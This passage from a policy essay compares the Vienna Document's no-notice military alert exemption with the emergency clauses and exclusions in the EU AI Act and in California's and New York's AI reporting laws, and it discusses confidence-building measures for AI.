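### The Vienna Document in late 2026

The existing rules meanwhile have much less effect than they once did. Russia stopped implementing them in early 2022, first suspending visits to verify its military data, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It seems to have decided separately to withdraw from the annual exchange of data. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) reports that the Russian delegation wrote to the Forum's chair on 16 January 2023 that it would not take part.

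Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023) reports that Russia, in its letter, blamed the refusal on the Czech Republic, which had suspended its commitments towards Russia, and on Ukraine, which had declined to join that year's exchange. Ukraine could not reasonably have been expected to send details of its units to every participating state while Russia, one of those states, was invading it.

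Many of the remaining states still exchange information and inspect one another, so the document now works best between countries that do not expect to fight each other. These states have not completely dropped the matter. In a statement circulated by the OSCE in June 2025, the Russian delegation complained about its critics' accusing tone and mentioned the formal reminders that states can receive about unmet military commitments.

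Revision is under discussion only in a loose sense. At the end of 2016 the states set up an informal forum, the Structured Dialogue, to talk about security without having to agree on a text. In 2026 its chair included the modernisation of the Vienna Document in the year's topics, alongside conventional arms control and the exchange of military information. The Russian delegation to the OSCE (2026) objected on 29 April that these subjects belonged solely to the Forum for Security Co-operation, where any decision needs Russia's consent.

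Russia took a harder line in December, around the annual meeting of foreign ministers in Lugano. Sputnik's *日丹诺娃：俄罗斯质疑欧安组织参与军控机制* (2026) quotes Russia's chief arms control delegate, Yulia Zhdanova, as calling it absolutely unacceptable for the OSCE to verify or monitor a future agreement. She cited Russia's experience with the OSCE's former monitoring mission in Ukraine. She objected to an independent role for the OSCE, which does not necessarily rule out inspections under the Vienna Document, since states carry those out themselves.

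Any new rules on alerts will more likely come with a settlement of the war than from the Forum's ordinary work. Graef (2025) suggested that the OSCE reassess its notification and observation requirements as part of such a process. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Reducing the Risks of Conventional Deterrence in Europe* describes a plan for zones where NATO meets Russia and Belarus. States would have to limit the size and character of exercises inside the zones, give notice of rapid deployment forces outside them, and admit observers. This would restrict surprise exercises near borders, where they are most dangerous, and leave armies freer to hold them elsewhere.

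A regional agreement would also need the consent of only the states that joined it, and the Vienna Document already encourages such agreements. But one covering the border between Russia and NATO would still need Russia's consent. Until Russia agrees, NATO members could adopt the stricter practice for their own alerts by sending a full notice and inviting observers on the first day. They would lose little, and could better answer Russia the next time it accused them of asking for openness they did not offer.

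## Exemptions in rules for reporting on AI

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have begun to require reports from the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Some of their rules let a company or public authority act first and report afterwards, as the alert exemption does. The closest parallel is in the EU's AI Act, which lets police start an urgent facial recognition search before a judge has approved it. The police must still ask for approval within 24 hours and stop if the judge refuses, whereas a state that uses the alert exemption never needs approval. The Act's exclusions for research and military use are looser still, since a developer that falls under them may never have to report.

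### Late notice and no notice

The alert exemption only delays notice, but the Vienna Document's geographical limit means that states don't have to give notice of exercises in Siberia at all. AI laws also contain both rules that delay reporting and rules that remove it, and the two are easy to confuse.

A late notice at least gives outsiders a statement to check. If a company reports in April that it began using a new model internally in January, a regulator can compare that with what the company told its investors in February. A company fully excluded from reporting makes no statement, so the regulator must learn of the model some other way before it can ask questions.

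Late notice has its own drawback, since surprise activity stops standing out once it becomes routine, but under a full exclusion unannounced activity doesn't stand out even at first.

### Notice of a large model in the EU

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has used a set amount of computation, originally 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 52*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

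The second starting point can make a notice due before the model passes the threshold rather than after. Suppose a company plans a 90-day training run that will pass the threshold on day 60. It reserved the chips months ago, so it knows by day 1 that the model will pass the threshold, and its notice is due by day 15. If the notice period started only when the model passed the threshold, the notice would be due on day 74.

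The company might reply that training runs sometimes fail, so nobody can know the outcome on day 1. But Recital 112, an explanatory passage in the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports the earlier date. It states that companies allocate computing resources in advance and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold.

Article 52 makes no exception for urgent or unplanned training. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but it makes that argument in the notice, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk when the company hasn't reported it. The OSCE has no comparable power to rule that a state should have given notice of an alert.

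A more serious difficulty is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and training is plainly development. If that exclusion overrode Article 52, companies would not have to give notice during training, and its words about knowing in advance would have little effect. Article 52 is the more specific rule, so it probably prevails for models that companies intend to sell. A company that trains a model only for its own use has a better argument for giving no notice.

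### Emergencies

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with those of wanted or missing people. The Act lets police use it in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack, and only where national law allows it. Each use needs advance approval from a judge or an independent authority, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* sets out.

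In a justified emergency, the police may start using the system without approval, provided they request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. They may also start before registering the system in an EU database, but the Act still requires an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights.

For example, suppose police switch on cameras at a railway station at 20:00 on Friday to look for a kidnapped child. They have until 20:00 on Saturday to send the request. The Act sets no deadline for the reply. If they find the child on Saturday morning, the search may end before any judge has considered the request, much as a 70-hour alert ends before observers are due. But the police still have to justify the search, and they would lose whatever they had collected if the request were refused.

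The Act does not limit how often police may start a search this way. If they treated most searches as urgent, judges would mostly review searches already under way, and a real emergency would be harder to tell from routine work. Other authorities might notice, because the police must notify two regulators of every use and the Commission publishes annual reports. Those reports are based on national reports, which must include the number of decisions on requests for approval and their results. The Act does not specifically require a separate count of urgent starts, though the Commission could easily add one to its reporting template.

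*Article 46* contains a looser emergency clause for "high-risk" AI systems, which normally have to pass a check against the Act's requirements (a conformity assessment) before anyone uses them. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can use an unassessed system and request approval "during or after the use". They must make the request without undue delay, but there is no 24-hour limit.

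The national regulator can approve the use only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. Member states can therefore challenge one another, as OSCE states can over an alert, but under the Act the Commission decides the dispute. If the regulator refuses approval, the authority must stop using the system and discard the results.

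Few of the requirements that Article 46 allows exemptions from have taken effect so far. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left both emergency clauses unchanged but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Research and military use

The Act has two exclusions for research, and both remain in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. One covers systems and models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. The other covers all research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Neither requires the developer to tell anyone that it is relying on the exclusion.

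The exclusion for work before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a developer can't claim it when trying out an unfinished product on the public. The exclusion for scientific systems does not cover ordinary products that scientists use, according to a recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. For example, a commercial chatbot stays under the Act even if a chemist uses it in the laboratory.

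The hardest cases will probably arise inside companies. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's own use in the EU. If engineers in Paris start relying on a new system for their daily work, the company has arguably put it into service without selling anything. But the company itself first judges whether its staff are using the system or still testing it, and an outsider may not be able to tell the difference.

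The Act also excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission's summary describes them too narrowly, as systems "exclusively designed" for those purposes. According to the recitals, the Act does not cover an army's use of a civilian system for military purposes. But it does cover systems sold for both military and civilian purposes, and military systems that police use for ordinary law enforcement, even temporarily.

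The word "exclusively" does restrict the exemption, but outsiders will struggle to enforce that restriction because much of the evidence is secret. According to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, it is difficult in practice to separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it does not. A government that uses AI to watch a protest and calls this national security makes that judgement itself, at least initially, much as a state does when it claims the alert exemption.

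The Vienna Document's notification thresholds are based on numbers of troops, tanks and guns, so they don't require an army to notify anyone when it puts a new AI system into service.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model. The public may therefore learn about the model on the day it is released, as neighbouring states learn about a no-notice alert exercise on the day it starts.

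Models that a company uses only internally come under a different rule. The California Legislature requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule", which the developer specifies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A company that starts using a new model the day after sending a summary could run it for about three months before the next one is due, or longer on a slower schedule.

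The developer submits these summaries confidentially, according to the bill text that Sidley reproduces. By contrast, a state using the alert exemption has to inform every other OSCE state. If California's officials misunderstand a summary, no rival developer or university will be able to correct them.

California requires AI developers to report sooner in an emergency, unlike the alert exemption, which lifts the requirement for prior notice. A developer normally has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

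New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a shorter ordinary deadline of 72 hours. Under Governor Kathy Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If engineers noticed strange behaviour on 1 March and concluded on 20 March that it was a critical safety incident, the New York report would be due by 23 March on the memo's wording. The Californian deadline would be either 16 March or 4 April, depending on which day counts as the discovery.

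The New York deadline could therefore fall later than the Californian one, even though 72 hours is much shorter than 15 days. The developer controls the pace of the investigation, and a slow investigation postpones the report. The developer must still report eventually, and according to the insurance publisher IRMI, the report must include the date of the incident, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

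New York's law also fully excludes academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the 2026 amendment bases the definition of a large developer, which has additional duties under the law, on revenue instead of computing power. A start-up with a huge computing budget and few customers could therefore avoid those duties. This is like requiring states to announce military exercises based on their defence budgets instead of the number of troops involved.

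Developers may also be able to report under federal rules instead. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the state office responsible for the Act can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting if it decides they are good enough.

### The provisions compared

The table compares these provisions on the four features that made the alert exemption easy to use.

| Provision | Who decides that it applies | Limit on its use | When scrutiny begins | Justification afterwards |
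|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert exemption | The host state | No agreed limit on size or frequency | Notice at the start; observers after 72 hours | None |
| EU: notice of a large model | The provider counts the computation; the Commission can step in | Two weeks | On notice, or when the Commission finds the model | The notice must show that the model meets the threshold |
| EU: urgent facial recognition | Police, then a judge or independent authority | Request within 24 hours; no cap on frequency | When the request arrives | Required; data deleted if refused |
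| EU: urgent use of a high-risk system | Police or civil protection, then the regulator | Request without undue delay; no cap on frequency | During or after use | Required; results discarded if refused |
| EU: research exclusions | The developer, at first | Scientific purpose only, or work before release | On release or use, if ever | None |
| EU: military and national security exclusion | The user or seller, at first | Excluded purposes only | Never under the Act, unless the purpose changes | None |
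| California: internal-use summaries | The developer can set the schedule | The schedule must be reasonable | When the summary arrives | The summary itself |
| California: incident reports | The developer, at first | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | When the report arrives | The report itself |
| New York: incident reports | The developer, at first | 72 hours from its determination | When the report arrives | Reasons why the incident qualifies |
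| New York: academic research | The institution, at first | Academic research only | Never under the Act | None |

The European emergency clauses share the alert exemption's basic weakness, that the party in a hurry decides whether the situation is urgent, but they correct it by giving someone else the final decision. The American deadlines give the developer more control over timing, though it must still report eventually. The full exclusions for research and military use protect least against false claims, because nobody has to make the claim in writing.

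### Borrowing from military confidence-building

Several researchers have suggested adapting confidence-building measures, a category that includes the Vienna Document, for AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop held by OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. It cites observers at military exercises and exchanges of data on troop movements as precedents.

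The participants chose six kinds of measure:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing information about incidents
- published descriptions of models, such as system cards
- watermarks and other records of where content came from
- joint attempts to find a model's weaknesses, and table-top exercises
- sharing datasets and evaluations

The list does not include advance notice of training or deployment. Incident sharing is the closest item to a notification rule, but a developer can share an incident only after it has happened. The list also does not specify what a participant could withhold in an emergency. The Vienna Document's trouble came from a provision of that kind, the exemption of no-notice alert activities from prior notification.

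Shoker and colleagues value such measures partly because they are often voluntary and easier to change than treaties, a point they take from a 2020 paper by Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney. They also cite Horowitz and Kahn for the idea that measures can start small and grow into formal rules. The European rules on exercises became stricter over time, but the Vienna Document has proved hard to change even though it is not a treaty.

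Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that it may be too early for arms control agreements on AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. Confidence-building measures are less demanding, since they rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the 2020 paper proposed that the leading AI countries use such measures to be more open about AI research related to military systems. That would address some of what the AI Act leaves out. But governments would be reporting to one another about their own armed forces, so an emergency exemption would raise much the same problems as in the Vienna Document.

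### How far the comparison goes

No AI exemption is known to have been misused in the way critics say Russia misused the alert exemption, so any lesson from the snap checks for AI rests on analogy. The lack of known cases isn't very reassuring, because the rules are so new. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that about a year after the Act's prohibitions took effect in February 2025, no authority had announced any enforcement action over them. New York's law has not yet taken effect. And a developer that wrongly relied on a research exclusion would file no notice for anyone to question.

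The biggest difference from the Vienna Document is that companies answer to regulators and courts. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, powers over AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. The Office's officials can enter the company's premises, copy records and question staff, and the Commission can fine the company for misleading answers. If the company obstructs the officials, national authorities can call in the police. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can also decide what a disputed phrase means. The Vienna Document has no such court and limits inspections to a yearly quota.

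These powers have a geographical limit, similar to the zone of application. AI Office inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, so a company that trains its models in Texas can keep them out of the building. They can still demand documents and explanations from the company, whereas OSCE states could not force Russia to provide either.

Another difference is that the states bound by the Vienna Document monitor one another as equals, and any exemption one state wins, such as the one NATO countries won for alerts, is also available to its rivals. An AI regulator doesn't train frontier models, so it doesn't itself benefit from a loose rule, although its government may want to attract AI companies. Governments do benefit from the national security exclusion, which they wrote partly for themselves.

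Notice is in one respect more important for AI than for military exercises, because AI training is harder to observe. A neighbour that receives no notice of an exercise can still see tanks leaving their barracks. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a nuclear treaty distinguished two outwardly identical missiles by measuring neutrons, and they argue that AI has no equivalent test for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. If a company delays its notice of a training run, or is exempt from giving it, regulators may not know that the run is happening.
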